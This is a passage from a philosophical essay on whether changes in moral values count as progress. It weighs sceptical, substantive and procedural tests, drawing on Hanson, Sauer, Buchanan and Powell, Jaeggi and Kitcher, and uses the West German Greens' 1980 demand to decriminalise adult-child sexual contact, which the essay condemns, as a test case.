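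A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post suggests that moral change could be a random walk with momentum, in which a society that has moved one way becomes more likely to keep moving that way. The first few steps would be accidental, but the long trend that followed would look purposeful. Schwitzgebel agrees, and suggests looking for trends across cultures rather than within one.

The third assumption can be tested. A random walk that ends 10 above its starting point after 100 steps has gone up 55 times and down 45, so if values change this way, reversals should be nearly as common as advances. Schwitzgebel proposes looking for trends that run the same way in many cultures, and for "magnetic" values that societies approach from far away and seldom leave. One difficulty is that societies copy one another, so a hundred countries abolishing slavery within a century would amount to far fewer than a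 hundred independent trials.

### Who has left the moral circle

Branwen argues that the apparent direction of moral history also depends on what people choose to count. He lists those who have dropped out of what Peter Singer called the "expanding circle" of moral concern, starting with the gods. In one ancient story, the god Pan stops a messenger on the road and complains that the messenger's city has neglected his sacrifices. The city's legislature listens respectfully and makes amends, which few modern legislatures would do.

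People also give the dead less weight than they once did. In 1379 William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, whose main purpose was to pray for his soul. He provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers. When the biologist Richard Dawkins, whom Branwen quotes, wrote about the college, it had one chaplain and no clerks, and said two prayers a year for Wykeham. English common law restricts trusts that would run for ever, and many people cannot name their great-grandparents. Europeans once ground up Egyptian mummies to make paint.

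One objection is that Pan does not exist, so nobody has excluded him. C. S. Lewis argued similarly that people who stop executing witches because they no longer believe in them have learned a fact and deserve no moral credit. Branwen thinks people apply this distinction selectively, treating a widening of the moral circle as moral progress and a narrowing as a correction of fact. If Lewis is right, some of the widening should not count as moral progress either. Someone who accepted Aristotle's claim that some people are slaves by nature, and then found that nobody is, would also have learned a fact.

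The gods are the weakest part of Branwen's case, because disbelief in gods is a reason to leave them out that doesn't depend on approving of one's own moral views. The dead are harder to dismiss. Everyone agrees that Wykeham existed and on what he wanted. The dispute is over whether anyone can wrong him now, which is a moral question, and many societies seem to have changed their answer to it without much argument.

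Other practices have gone back and forth. Branwen describes parts of northern Europe that used little judicial torture before Roman rule, more under it and less after it. They returned to torture when centralising states revived Roman law, and later abandoned it. Whether legalising abortion widened or narrowed the circle depends on whether one counts the fetus as inside it.

None of this gives reason to doubt that enslaved people and women gained moral standing, or that they should have. But it undermines a common argument for further reforms, that the moral circle has always widened and so the next widening will also prove to be progress.

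### Cultural drift under weak selection

The economist Robin Hanson distrusts modern values for a different reason. *My Culture Posts*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, puts the April 2024 essay "Beware Cultural Drift" first, and *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* outlines a talk from the same year. Hanson thinks competition between species does more for adaptation than competition within them, and that the same is true of cultures. Members of a society share their deepest norms, so it takes competition with other societies to weed out the bad ones. For most of history there were many separate societies, and famine and war removed some whose norms served them badly. Over the last few centuries, the number of cultures has fallen sharply, and famine and war have become rarer. Norms have kept changing, but much less now stops a harmful change from lasting.

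Hanson calls a change harmful if it makes a culture less able to survive and spread. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that it isn't clear what "maladaptive" could mean for values, since people use their values to decide which parts of life they want more of. Hanson can answer that a culture whose values lead it to die out has failed by a standard that doesn't depend on its approval. But this is not a moral standard. The selection that he thinks has weakened also favoured societies that conquered and enslaved their neighbours. His argument better supports the narrower claim that if famine and rivalry once checked people's values from outside, people today have lost one reason to trust their own.

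Hanson applies this doubt to himself. Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as saying that he will stay loyal to his loved ones but not to his culture, including its key norms, because he can't. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he reports that the most common objection he met was a reluctance to question inherited morals. Many people were horrified by the idea of encouraging cultures that disagreed with them about slavery, democracy or gender equality. People would react this way whether their values had drifted or were right.

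In a more recent post, *Staying Like Foragers* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson tries to measure the direction of change. He asked three AI language models to find 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods between 1400 and 2026, and to score how far each moved towards the style of foragers. These scores are weak evidence because the models also chose the changes, so Branwen's worry about selective counting applies. A consistent direction would count against a pure random walk, but not against value drift, which can also keep to one direction.

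### Evidence that opinion moves in a predictable direction

The best evidence against pure randomness comes from a model of how moral opinions change, published in 2019 by Pontus Strimling, Irina Vartanova, Fredrik Jansson and Kimmo Eriksson. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* summarises it. The model starts from the finding that liberals respond mainly to moral arguments about harm and fairness, while conservatives respond to these and to arguments about authority, loyalty and purity. It predicts that when people discuss an issue, more of them will switch to the side with better support from arguments about harm and fairness than away from it, and that they will switch faster when that side's advantage is larger.

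The researchers measured this advantage for 74 issues and compared it with 44 years of American polling. The model correctly predicted which positions would gain support among both liberals and conservatives and which would gain it fastest. Same-sex marriage gained support quickly because the arguments for it are about fairness, while those against it are about authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia and on banning pornography moved more slowly because there are strong arguments on both sides. Nautilus' *Is the Psychology of Greta Thunberg's Climate Activism Effective?* quotes the researchers as also calling abortion rights, affirmative action and suicide less clear-cut.

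The measure would be circular if people credited their own side with the arguments about fairness. In *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) found that liberals and conservatives largely agree about which arguments support which position, whatever they think of the position.

If discussion drives the change, people who discuss politics more should have moved further. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) looked for this in two American surveys, one covering 81 issues and 4,395 people and the other 27 issues and 17,653 people. Liberals who reported more frequent discussion were more likely to hold the liberal opinion, but among conservatives discussion made little difference. This fits the theory if conservatives hear persuasive arguments on both sides. But the surveys cannot show that discussion caused the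 difference, since liberals with firm opinions may enjoy talking about them.

*Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) gives more direct evidence of the cause, from an experiment in which 375 people read moral arguments for a position on nine issues. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, arguments about care and fairness could persuade both liberals and conservatives, while the more conservative arguments mostly persuaded people who were already conservative. The experiment is small, and a change of answer after reading an argument may not last, but the result supports the mechanism assumed in the polling study.

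Together these studies make it very unlikely that American opinion on these issues was a pure random walk. They cover a few decades in one country, so they provide much less evidence about the centuries in which slavery ended. Strimling also told Nautilus that the effect depends on people discussing the questions, so it might not appear where a government prevents that discussion.

Change in one direction still does not prove improvement. Suppose that each year 4 per cent of the people who hold position B switch to A, and 2 per cent of those who hold A switch to B. Support for A will approach two-thirds from any starting point, because at that level equal numbers switch each way. If A starts with 10 per cent support, it gains 3.4 percentage points in the first year. This example has the steady trend and the magnetic value that Schwitzgebel proposes to look for, yet nothing in it makes A morally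 better than B. The trend requires only that arguments for A persuade more people, and a false claim about harm may persuade as many people as a true one.

Moral change could also have a consistent direction for reasons other than the discovery of moral truth. In *Testing Moral Progress*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies to Michael Huemer, a realist who explains the spread of liberal values by the gradual discovery of moral truth. Hanson says that one of the two main ways in which national values differ is strongly correlated with wealth. Nations move towards the values of rich countries as they grow richer, and an unusual jump in wealth brings an unusual jump in values. He infers that wealth causes most of the change. The philosopher Nathan Cofnas explains the spread of liberal values partly by self-interest and partly by empathy, which grows as prosperous societies suppress violence.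 He argues that moral beliefs based on empathy have an evolutionary explanation that does not depend on their being true, so convergence on liberalism does not support realism. He thinks it does not support anti-realism either.

Hanson even treats the steadiness of the trend as evidence against moral learning. Someone who rates the moral importance of fish at 3 out of 10, but fully expects to rate it at 5 after more thought, should rate it at 5 now. An ideal reasoner's future changes of opinion should therefore be unpredictable, like changes in a share price. This is correct for ideal reasoners, but real people learn slowly, and teachers can often predict what their pupils will come to believe. So a steady trend rules out perfectly efficient learning, but ordinary learning remains one of several possible explanations.

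One reply is that morality is mostly about harm and fairness, so a tilt towards them brings people closer to the truth. That may well be right, but it is a moral judgement by people who already hold those values. A sceptic will say that they are using the outcome of the process to justify the process.

### What the sceptic must say about West Germany

Sceptics can easily explain why the reformers of 1980 were so sure of themselves, but they have to explain the reversal in the same way. If the reformers' approval was no evidence for their demand, the Greens' later approval of having dropped it is no evidence that they were right to drop it. On the strict sceptical view, nobody can say that the reversal corrected a mistake.

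This makes the case much less useful to sceptics than it first appears. People cite it as a warning that confident reformers can do terrible things in the name of progress, but the warning depends on trusting the later verdict. Sceptics can still argue that at least one of the two confident verdicts was wrong, because they contradict each other. This shows that confident people can be wrong, but it doesn't show that the reformers of 1980 were wrong.

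The moral-argument theory gives sceptics some support here. The reformers argued from liberty and equality, and their opponents answered with arguments about harm and power. Nobody has measured these arguments as Strimling and his colleagues did for the American issues, but the theory seems able to explain both the rise and the fall of the demand, whichever side was right.

The critics' claims about harm were better supported, however. The reformers had no reliable data for theirs, and victims later described what "non-violent" contact had been like. Both sides already agreed that it was wrong to harm a child, so this testimony counted against the reformers' demand without any change of moral framework. A sceptic who still calls the reversal just another change has to doubt that shared belief as well. A different history might have produced people who did not care whether children suffered,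 but an argument from that possibility is much closer to the argument that we might be brains in vats.

The earlier arithmetic also counts against the strict sceptic. If people approve of 95 per cent of good reforms and 80 per cent of bad ones, and regret the rest, then regret is four times as likely after a bad reform as after a good one. If a reform was equally likely to be good or bad, regret would raise the chance that it was bad from 50 to 80 per cent, while approval would barely change it. The rates are invented, and party leaders may express regret because they want votes. But to deny that regret is evidence at all, sceptics would have to claim that people regret good reforms as often as bad ones, and the symmetry argument gives no reason to think so.

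A more modest sceptic could say only that the Greens' confidence in their later view adds nothing to the argument about consent or to the victims' testimony. This seems right, but the argument and the testimony are still evidence that the reformers had made a mistake.

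## The view that progress is judged by the moral standards we now hold

People who say that the Greens were right to drop their demand rely on present moral beliefs about what consent requires and how seriously abuse wrongs a child. Defenders of a substantive test, who judge a change by its result, see nothing wrong with this. Someone who set aside every moral belief to judge slavery impartially would have no basis for judging it.

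Defenders of this view often compare ethics with science. Chemists judge theories from 1700 by today's chemistry, and nobody takes this as a reason to doubt that chemistry has advanced. *Moral Teleology* points out that people who call present technology or mathematics superior also have to use present criteria, because they have no others.

The moral criteria can be simple. Sauer's examples are that it is bad when children die young and that there is nothing objectionable about sex between consenting adults. A steep fall in infant mortality is progress by the first criterion, and gay people's freedom to live without fear is progress by the second. He is arguing against the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, who judges a change by how it comes about.

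Buchanan and Powell say openly that they take a broadly liberal outlook for granted. Sauer shares that outlook, but he can see why readers who don't would find the assumption unsatisfying.

Philosophers can assume less by starting from judgements that nearly everybody shares. Charlie Blunden notes in *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, on the Blog of the APA, that many of them start from the wrongness of slavery, a judgement that the main rival moral theories all support. They can treat such wide agreement as good evidence but not proof. There is much less agreement on other questions. In a 2020 survey by the Pew Research Center, 94 per cent of people in Sweden said that society should accept homosexuality, against 7 per cent in Nigeria. It may be obvious in Sweden that growing acceptance is progress, but it isn't obvious in Nigeria.

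### Sauer's reply to the sceptic

Sauer treats the symmetry argument as ordinary scepticism, which would threaten physics as much as ethics, and also gives two reasons to think past and present are not on an equal footing.

Later moral views often grew out of earlier ones. *Moral Teleology* describes a society of chess players. If they all woke up as poker players, they would have no good reason to look down on chess. But suppose instead that chess had worked well for some people and badly for many, and that some players protested and won a few poker-like rules, then more. The new game suited more people, neighbouring societies copied it, and only a minority wanted chess back. These players prefer poker partly because of what they learned from playing chess. Sauer thinks evolutionary biology grew out of a religious picture of nature in a similar way, after that picture's predictions failed.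 He says people who want schools to "teach the controversy" about evolution are pretending that the controversy hasn't already happened.

Sauer turns this into what he calls a Millian test, which compares two arrangements by which one people prefer once they have tried both. John Stuart Mill proposed comparing pleasures in this way. Sauer knows of no society that gave up slavery, human sacrifice, witch burning or rape within marriage and later wanted it back. He compares a society that has given up one of these practices to someone who has tried crystal meth and warns a person who is about to start. But the former user's preference is only evidence that giving up the drug was progress. It was progress because life without the drug is better, and it would still have been progress if someone had forced the user to stop.

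His other reason is that past societies were never unanimous. The enslaved and many other southerners wanted to abolish slavery in the American South, though people say that "they" thought it was fine. Sauer believes that small elites, not whole cultures, approved of nearly all such practices. This is too simple, because footbinding, as Buchanan and Powell describe it, began among wealthy families but spread to the general population, where false beliefs about its health benefits helped keep it going. Still, their account partly supports him. A family that stopped before its neighbours would have damaged its daughters' chances of marriage, so many families may have kept up a practice they disliked.

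The existence of dissenters corrects the sceptic's thought experiment, because someone born in Virginia in 1800 might have been a slave rather than a planter who was sure that slavery was right. It doesn't settle who was right, since almost every norm has dissenters, and the West German reformers were dissenters too.

### How much depends on the word "proper"

Buchanan and Powell use the term "surplus moral constraints" for the norms that proper demoralization removes. Such norms can do harm even when no law enforces them, as when a gay man goes his whole life without a partner because he believes that homosexuality is sinful. But a gain in freedom isn't enough to show progress, because people would also gain freedom by dropping a norm they ought to keep.

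Whether a change counts as progress therefore depends entirely on what "proper" means. Many Germans under Nazism came to think it permissible, or even a duty, to treat Jews in ways they had previously thought it wrong to treat anyone. Supporters of eugenics in the United States and elsewhere accepted compulsory sterilisation because they believed, falsely, that "defective" heredity threatened civilisation. In both cases people dropped a moral prohibition and thought they were right to do so.

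Buchanan and Powell consider a rule for telling the difference. People should drop a norm if nobody can give a sound reason for keeping it and somebody can give a good moral reason for dropping it. For a liberal, a sound reason has to appeal to the freedom and welfare of individuals, so tradition or religious authority alone is not enough. They reject the rule as too simple, because a norm may have useful effects that nobody has noticed. Their example is the stigma against unmarried mothers, which is cruel to those mothers but might conceivably leave women better off overall in an unjust society that gives unmarried mothers no support. Deciding whether to drop the stigma would require predicting what would happen without it and judging whether the benefit to some women could justify the harm to others.

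For this reason Buchanan and Powell trust hindsight more than foresight. Opponents predicted that interracial marriage would bring social chaos and that same-sex marriage would damage the institution of marriage, and neither happened. Buchanan and Powell also recommend trying reforms in stages, so that mistakes stay small and reversible, as when a few jurisdictions legalise same-sex marriage before others do. But they think people can rightly condemn a norm at once if it causes horrific suffering, mostly benefits one group and plainly has no justification.

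Buchanan and Powell are just as cautious about their own standards, and call their whole account of moral progress provisional. People have often been wrong about morality, and the biases that misled them are still common. As an example of bias caused by inequality, they cite a letter, quoted by Alexis de Tocqueville, in which an affectionate French noblewoman turns from family matters to the execution of some villagers who had protested against taxes, and calls the execution a fine example. Present societies are unequal too, so their members may have similar blind spots. This is a good reason for humility, but people can't tell from it which of their present beliefs to give up.

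### The expanding circle and the argument from convergence

The word "proper" would be unnecessary if a single criterion identified the good changes. The best-known candidate is Peter Singer's expanding circle of moral concern, a phrase he took from the historian William Lecky. Buchanan and Powell say that Singer can be read as claiming that moral progress consists in this widening, although he may be leaving other kinds of progress aside.

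Expansion of the moral circle leaves out too much to be the only criterion of progress. *Moral Teleology* cites Michael Huemer's point that the loss of taboos on premarital sex and the abolition of duelling did not bring anyone new into the circle. The criterion also can't separate good expansions from bad ones. Many people doubt that a corporation should count as a person, and few regret that courts no longer put pigs on trial. Buchanan and Powell add that concern for strangers could grow until people cared too little about those close to them. People need other moral beliefs to decide such cases.

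Huemer's own, more ambitious argument, from 2016, is that moral truth best explains the long convergence on liberal values. If he is right, people have a reason to trust liberal standards other than already accepting them. Even someone with no moral views could observe the convergence and look for its cause.

Huemer faces rival explanations such as rising wealth, and *Moral Teleology* objects that there is no convergence to explain, because people in all cultures have always shared the same basic values. The Blog of the APA cites research that partly supports this objection, finding that people almost everywhere value caring for family, returning favours, sharing resources fairly and respecting property. But the Swedish and Nigerian figures suggest that people who share basic values can still disagree sharply about how to apply them. If slaveholding societies also held these values, sharing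 them was not enough to prevent slavery.

Even if Huemer's argument succeeds, it supports the trend as a whole, but not every proposal that reformers present as its next step. The West German reformers presented their demand as such a step.

### How the West German demand fares

Anyone whose only criterion for progress was either the expansion of the moral circle or the removal of prohibitions would have had to approve of the demand, because it would have extended a right to children and removed a prohibition. A follower of Singer would reply that the circle is about whose interests count, and that an abuser sacrifices the child's interests to his own. This is correct, but the reformers denied that the contact harmed children. Answering them requires showing what the child's interests are, which the size of the circle cannot establish.

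The demand also grew out of an existing outlook, through protest and what its supporters took for new scientific knowledge. So the fact that a new view grew out of an old one doesn't by itself show that it is better. The simple rule about surplus constraints wouldn't have stopped the reformers either, because they thought that only an inherited taboo supported the prohibition and that children would be better off without it. A liberal who understood the harm and saw that a child cannot consent would have applied the same rule and kept the law.

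The substantive test is therefore only as good as the beliefs people bring to it, though some beliefs are easier to check than others. The Blog of the APA suggests separating the factual and moral parts of a moral judgement. "Homosexuality is unnatural and therefore wrong" combines a false claim about nature, since many other animals engage in homosexual behaviour, with the principle that whatever is unnatural is wrong, which would condemn dental anaesthetics. The reformers' judgement can be split in the same way. They had no reliable evidence for the factual claim that contact without force does no lasting harm. The principle that an act is permissible if it does no lasting harm would also excuse reading someone's diary, provided the owner never found out.

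Trying the reform on a small scale, as Buchanan and Powell recommend for other reforms, would have given children little protection. Kentler arranged only a few placements in West Berlin, which Germans now call the Kentler experiment, and the authorities could have ended them at any time. But placements with one foster father, whom Kentler himself supervised, went on for thirty years, and nobody could undo what the men had done to the boys. A trial can show that a reform is a mistake only if someone independent listens to the people living under it.

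The Millian test gives the right result here, because survivors of the placements have described the harm, and nobody who hears them could think they preferred the arrangement. But most of the public heard from them only decades later. To apply the test in 1980, a delegate would have had to ask people whom adults had already abused.

### Who counts as having tried both

Parliament never legalised the contact, so West German society as a whole never lived under the reform. The boys in the placements did in practice, but so did the men who abused them, some of whom would presumably have wanted it to continue. Slavery raises the same difficulty. Many Virginia planters lived both with slavery and without it, and few can have preferred its abolition. The Millian test therefore needs a rule about whose preference counts. An obvious rule is to ask the people a practice harms, but the two sides in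 a moral dispute often disagree about who these are, and some possible victims, such as animals, cannot answer.

Another problem is that the people who have lived under both arrangements eventually die. No living American has lived under legal chattel slavery, so present opposition to slavery does not come from people who have experienced both. Those freed in the 1860s and earlier could compare the two, and their testimony is far better evidence than the confidence of their descendants today.

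Experience can also distort a preference. The drug in Harman's example harms its users but makes them glad they took it, so people who have lived both with and without the drug prefer the worse life. Sauer's comparison with crystal meth works because the person giving the warning has stopped, whereas someone still addicted might recommend the drug. One could exclude the views of people whose judgement the drug has damaged. But after a change of values, each side may think the other's judgement is damaged, which is the self-correction problem again.

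Societies have also gone back to practices they had given up. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and restored it in 1802. The Russian criminal code of 1922 did not punish sex between men, but the Soviet government made it a crime again in 1934. These reversals count against the simple claim that societies don't ask for such practices back.

Defenders of the test can ask who wanted the reversal. Napoleon's government and the planters wanted slavery back, but the freed people of Saint-Domingue fought a French army to prevent it and founded Haiti in 1804. Gay men in the Soviet Union had no say in the ban. This reply seems right, but it replaces the society's preference with the victims' preference. The difference matters because reversals can last. Russia kept its ban until 1993, so for nearly sixty years anyone who relied on the policy of a society that had tried both would have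 got the wrong answer.

### Self-congratulation and circularity

Critics object that people who judge the past and other cultures by their own standards are congratulating themselves, and that colonial powers used such judgements to excuse conquest. Sauer replies that one can judge a culture without conquering it, just as adults can say they read better than seven-year-olds without using force against them. People who live in a morally worse society are also not necessarily worse people, since they may be unable to change it on their own. He adds that if nobody could judge another culture, non-Western societies could not condemn the West either, which makes this an odd rule to adopt out of concern for the victims of colonialism.

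Present moral standards can count against present societies. *Moral Teleology*, for example, says that most modern societies imprison too many people for far too long. But such criticism mainly shows where people fall short of their standards, while the circularity objection is about the standards themselves.

That objection has less force where the old and new outlooks share a standard. Slaveholders also knew that cruelty was wrong, although they made excuses for their own. Both sides can also recognise the failed predictions that Buchanan and Powell list. A conservative who expected interracial marriage to bring chaos could see, without adopting liberal views, that it had not.

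If the two sides share too little for this, defenders of liberal values can look at the conditions in which people come to hold those values. The Blog of the APA describes an argument of this kind by the philosopher Nicholas Smyth. Across the countries in the World Values Survey, support for personal freedom and equal opportunity depends more on material security, education and access to information than on region or religious tradition. These conditions help people find the truth in science and mathematics, so Smyth thinks they probably help in morality too. His argument assumes that people learn about morality in much the same way as they learn about the world, but not that liberal values are correct. The West German case also shows that such conditions can do little to settle moral disagreements within one society, since the reformers and the feminists who proved them wrong both lived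 in a rich, well-educated country with a free press.

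## The view that progress is judged by how a change comes about

Smyth supports liberal values by looking at the conditions in which people come to hold them. Defenders of a procedural test judge a single change in a similar way, by asking how it came about, and in particular who got a hearing and whether people learned from experience. People already judge trials partly in this way. If they know the judge took a bribe, they can tell that the trial was unfair without knowing whether the accused was guilty. If people could describe a good way of changing their values without assuming which values are right, they could avoid circular reasoning by checking a change without relying on the values it produced.

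*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) adapts a distinction that the philosopher John Rawls made about justice. A perfect procedure always produces the right result. An imperfect one does so more or less reliably. Criminal trials, for example, usually convict the guilty but sometimes fail. Both kinds presuppose a standard for the right result that is independent of the procedure. A pure procedure has no such standard, and its result is right only because the procedure produced it. A fair lottery is a pure procedure because nobody deserved to win before the draw.

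Only a pure procedure would let people judge progress without moral standards for results. An imperfect one could still be useful, but someone would first have to find out that it tends to produce good changes, which would require another way of recognising them.

### Progress as learning from crises

Rahel Jaeggi defends a theory of this kind in *Progress and Regression* (2025). She argues that progress is a way of changing rather than movement toward a goal. Hikers make progress by getting closer to a summit they chose beforehand, but whoever made the first wheel was not aiming at a racing car. People solved the problem in front of them, their solution led to new problems, and they solved some of those too. Jaeggi thinks societies improve in the same way.

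Jaeggi does not count every solved problem as progress. Suppose a farming society goes hungry because no rain has fallen for months. The food shortage is a first-order problem. If droughts come regularly and the society still builds no granaries, it also has a second-order problem, because something in its institutions or beliefs prevents it from responding. In her view, a society makes progress when it overcomes second-order problems and so becomes better at learning. It regresses when something blocks its learning or makes it lose abilities it once had, as she thinks happened when Europe turned to fascism.

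Jaeggi holds that people discover what is good by seeing where a successful process of learning leads, whereas most people would say that we have to know what is good before we can call a change progress. Fuerstein, in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, explains one attraction of Jaeggi's view. Different societies face different problems, and a problem may have several solutions, so Jaeggi does not have to measure every society against a single ideal.

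Zurn (2020), in *Political Progress*, defends a similar view against a dilemma posed by the philosopher Amy Allen. She argues that the standards of progress are either timeless, which thinkers in Jaeggi's tradition do not believe, or local, in which case people who apply them are merely congratulating themselves. Zurn replies that to establish progress, it is enough to show that present arrangements solve problems that earlier ones could not. A society has regressed if it can no longer solve problems that its earlier arrangements could.

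This view works only if people agree on what the problems are. Jaeggi accepts that a society's norms influence what it sees as a problem, so a change of norms can also change which problems it recognises. This raises the self-correction problem again, because a society that stopped caring about the suffering of its slaves would see one problem fewer, and by its own standards it would have become better at solving problems. Wagner (2025), in *Processual Progress, the Deflation of History, and the De-substantiation of Problems*, doubts both parts of Jaeggi's claim that societies "do not have goals, they solve problems".

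### Learning without progress, and progress without learning

Sauer objects that people can also use what they learn to commit atrocities. At the Wannsee Conference of 1942, Nazi officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews. They skilfully drew on experience to solve what they regarded as a problem.

Jaeggi can answer that this was first-order problem-solving by a regime that had already destroyed the free press and the opposition from which a society might learn of its mistakes. That's a fair description of Nazi Germany, but the officials didn't think they had anything to learn from the people they were murdering. To count the silencing of those people as a failure to learn, one has to believe that what happened to them mattered. Jaeggi's reply therefore depends on a moral assumption, though a safe one, since nearly everyone accepts it.

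Sauer also objects that some improvements, such as the banning of thalidomide and the legal recognition of same-sex marriage, involve no learning of Jaeggi's kind. Thalidomide is a poor example. Doctors noticed that the sedative was causing birth defects, and several countries then tightened their rules for testing new medicines, which is very close to building granaries after a drought. Same-sex marriage is a better example, because lawmakers simply opened an existing institution to people they had excluded for no good reason.

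Zurn would say that an improvement without learning is only good luck, so a fall in crime because people have moved away would not count as progress. This dispute is partly verbal, like the one over Caracalla's edict. But someone who worries that a reform was a mistake wants to know whether it left people better or worse off, and knowing how much they learned from it would not answer that question.

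### Kitcher's ideal conversation

Philip Kitcher's *Moral Progress* (2021) is more definite about who should take part in the learning. He bases his method on the abolition of slavery, wider opportunities for women and the growing acceptance of same-sex love. In *A method for moral progress* (2022), he calls these changes "progress from" rather than "progress to", because people were escaping a bad situation and did not need to know where they would end up.

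He calls his method democratic contractualism. It begins when someone resents a situation that the accepted morality permits. If the complaint is urgent, people should discuss it in a conversation as close to ideal as possible. An ideal conversation includes the perspectives of everyone affected. Nobody may rely on claims that conflict with the best available information, and the participants must engage with one another sympathetically, as equals. A change is justified if the participants in such a conversation would endorse it. It is progress if it would survive an endless series of further justified changes.

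Nobody can hold an endless series of conversations, so on this view people can never be certain that a change was progress. Kitcher still intends the method for real people, according to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*. A person deciding alone can try to imagine what the others would say.

To explain why the outcome of a conversation should have any moral authority, Kitcher describes how morality began. In his account, early humans lived in groups but had limited sympathy for one another, which caused constant trouble, and they invented shared norms to reduce it. Sodoma, in *Functionalist Conceptions of Moral Progress and the Plurality of Ways of Life*, points out that a theory like this gives a criterion for progress without specifying an end state. A change is progress if it helps a system of norms serve its function better.

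She also mentions the worry that such theories might approve of immoral norms, and assumes that some version can avoid this. It isn't obvious how, since a caste system that everybody accepted might keep the peace very well. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* makes the related point that if people value the procedure only because it spares them unpleasant conflicts, they have a prudent reason to follow it, but this doesn't show that the result is morally better.

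### Why conversation may not be enough

A commentator in Kitcher's own book objects that much moral progress has come about through power rather than conversation. Kellogg's review, *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"* (2022), quotes the remark and observes that nobody invited the suffragists to converse. Kitcher regards this as the kind of mistake that a better method would correct.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that people keep making moral mistakes because power biases their judgement. People with power over others seldom have to answer to them, and easily mistake what suits themselves for what is right. Thinking harder may not help, because the bias affects the thinking too. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes her lecture on abolition, which opens with the life of John Newton, who took part in the slave trade. Newton was deeply religious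 but had no moral scruples about the trade. He looked back on it with horror only late in life, after the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge it seriously.

Anderson concludes that the powerful need others to challenge them. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) recounts how campaigners in Britain sent parliament large numbers of petitions and organised a boycott of slave-grown sugar that crossed social and religious divides. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution held the movement back for a time. Persistent activists at home and the resistance of enslaved people across the Atlantic revived it, and parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833. Enslaved people's resistance was also evidence against the claim that they were content.

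People also learn by trying out new arrangements, which Anderson (2014), borrowing Mill's phrase, calls "experiments in living" in *The Quest for Free Labor*. She studies how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States organised work after slavery, and argues that people are more likely to correct moral biases if everyone affected helps set up and interpret these experiments. Interpretation matters because people can disagree about whether the same result is a success. After emancipation, many freed people in Jamaica left the plantations to farm for themselves, and sugar exports fell, which a planter would call a failure but a family growing food on its own land might not.

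Anderson claims only that participation makes correction more likely, so hers is an imperfect procedure in Rawls's sense. Her evidence is also limited to one country, Britain, where growing industries were giving influence to people who had little stake in slavery. That may have mattered as much as the campaign did. Contention by itself isn't a sign of being right either, since slaveholders contended too, and in the United States they went to war. Anderson favours contention by the oppressed, so applying her account requires knowing who is oppressed. That is partly a factual question about who can force whom to do what, and it's often easier to answer than the moral question in dispute.

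### How to tell which procedures are good

Kitcher finds the features of his ideal conversation by studying the history of undoubted moral progress. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* points out that choosing these cases requires first judging that changes such as the abolition of slavery were for the better. The procedure therefore depends on the judgements it was meant to replace.

Defenders can reply that the method depends on only a few cases. Someone can calibrate a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water, then use it to measure temperatures that nobody knew beforehand. In the same way, people could start from the wrongness of slavery, work out how reformers came to recognise it, and apply the method to questions on which they disagree. This reduces the circularity, because people who disagree about almost everything else can still agree on the starting point. But one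 of Kitcher's three cases is the acceptance of same-sex love, and someone who doesn't regard that as progress will not trust a method calibrated on it.

Kitcher's way of studying the cases raises a further difficulty. The paper quotes his advice to compress the history and "focus only on the heroes", but nobody can learn what distinguishes good reforms from bad ones by looking only at the good ones. Listening to excluded groups is evidence of progress only if it is more common in good changes than in bad ones, and the same is true of later approval. A fair test of the method therefore has to include failures.

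The paper also raises an objection about what Kitcher calls false consciousness, in which people accept an unfair restriction on themselves and so do not complain. Many women, for instance, once agreed that certain ambitions were not for women. Because a method that starts from complaints will miss such cases, Kitcher adds that societies should review such restrictions periodically even if nobody has challenged them. The paper replies that a pure proceduralist has no reason to do so, since on this theory there is no problem without a complaint. Anyone who says the restriction was wrong all along is using a standard from outside the procedure.

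The paper still treats the prospects of a pure procedure as an open question. A procedure that isn't pure could still be useful, just as imperfect tests are useful to doctors. A change that came about through bribery or censorship, for example, deserves suspicion whatever one thinks of its result. But an imperfect procedure can't establish its own reliability.

### Whether a better procedure would have stopped the West German reformers

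Zurn mentions a widely accepted condition for political learning, that many different protest movements should have a say in forming opinion. The early Greens had come out of such movements, and they took inclusion more seriously than most parties do. They let minorities write their own parts of the programme, which helped a demand to legalise sexual contact with children get through.

A delegate in 1980 who thought as Jaeggi does could also have argued convincingly that the reformers had learned from experience. The delegate could have said that the old law on public morality had failed, that the Nazi period seemed to show where sexual repression led, and that conservatives were refusing to learn from either. In hindsight, the reformers were the ones who had stopped learning. They dismissed objections because of who made them, and they passed over Ferenczi's argument even when it was back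 in print. But at the time each side could accuse the other of failing to learn, and a delegate would have needed to know something about children and harm to decide between them.

Kitcher's conditions are more specific, and a few of them would have helped the reformers. He wants people to begin with sympathy for whoever brings a complaint, and here that included paedophile activists. He also wants societies to review whether they are right to treat some ways of living as unsuitable for certain groups, and a reformer could have said that the prohibition restricted children in this way. However, these principles only determine which questions deserve discussion. An answer must still be endorsed in a conversation that includes everyone's perspective.

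The condition about information is weaker than it looks. By the late 1970s, most specialists believed that contact without force was mostly harmless, so a delegate who trusted them would have thought the party had met the condition. Anyone who asked for the data would have found little of it reliable. But the principle, as Kellogg lists it, requires only that proposals and the judgements behind them be consistent with the best available information. When there is hardly any information, almost every claim is consistent with it. The condition would have worked better if it had required positive evidence that a reform was safe.

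The inclusion condition would have exposed the error. The party did not hear from children or from adults who had survived abuse. Activists even brought children to its congresses, and the party failed to look closely at what was happening to them. Whatever their views about sex, delegates could have noticed the gap by listing the people the reform would affect and checking who had not been heard. In this respect the procedural test does better than the substantive one, because the reformers' beliefs about harm and consent were mistaken and judging the demand by them would have misled the reformers.

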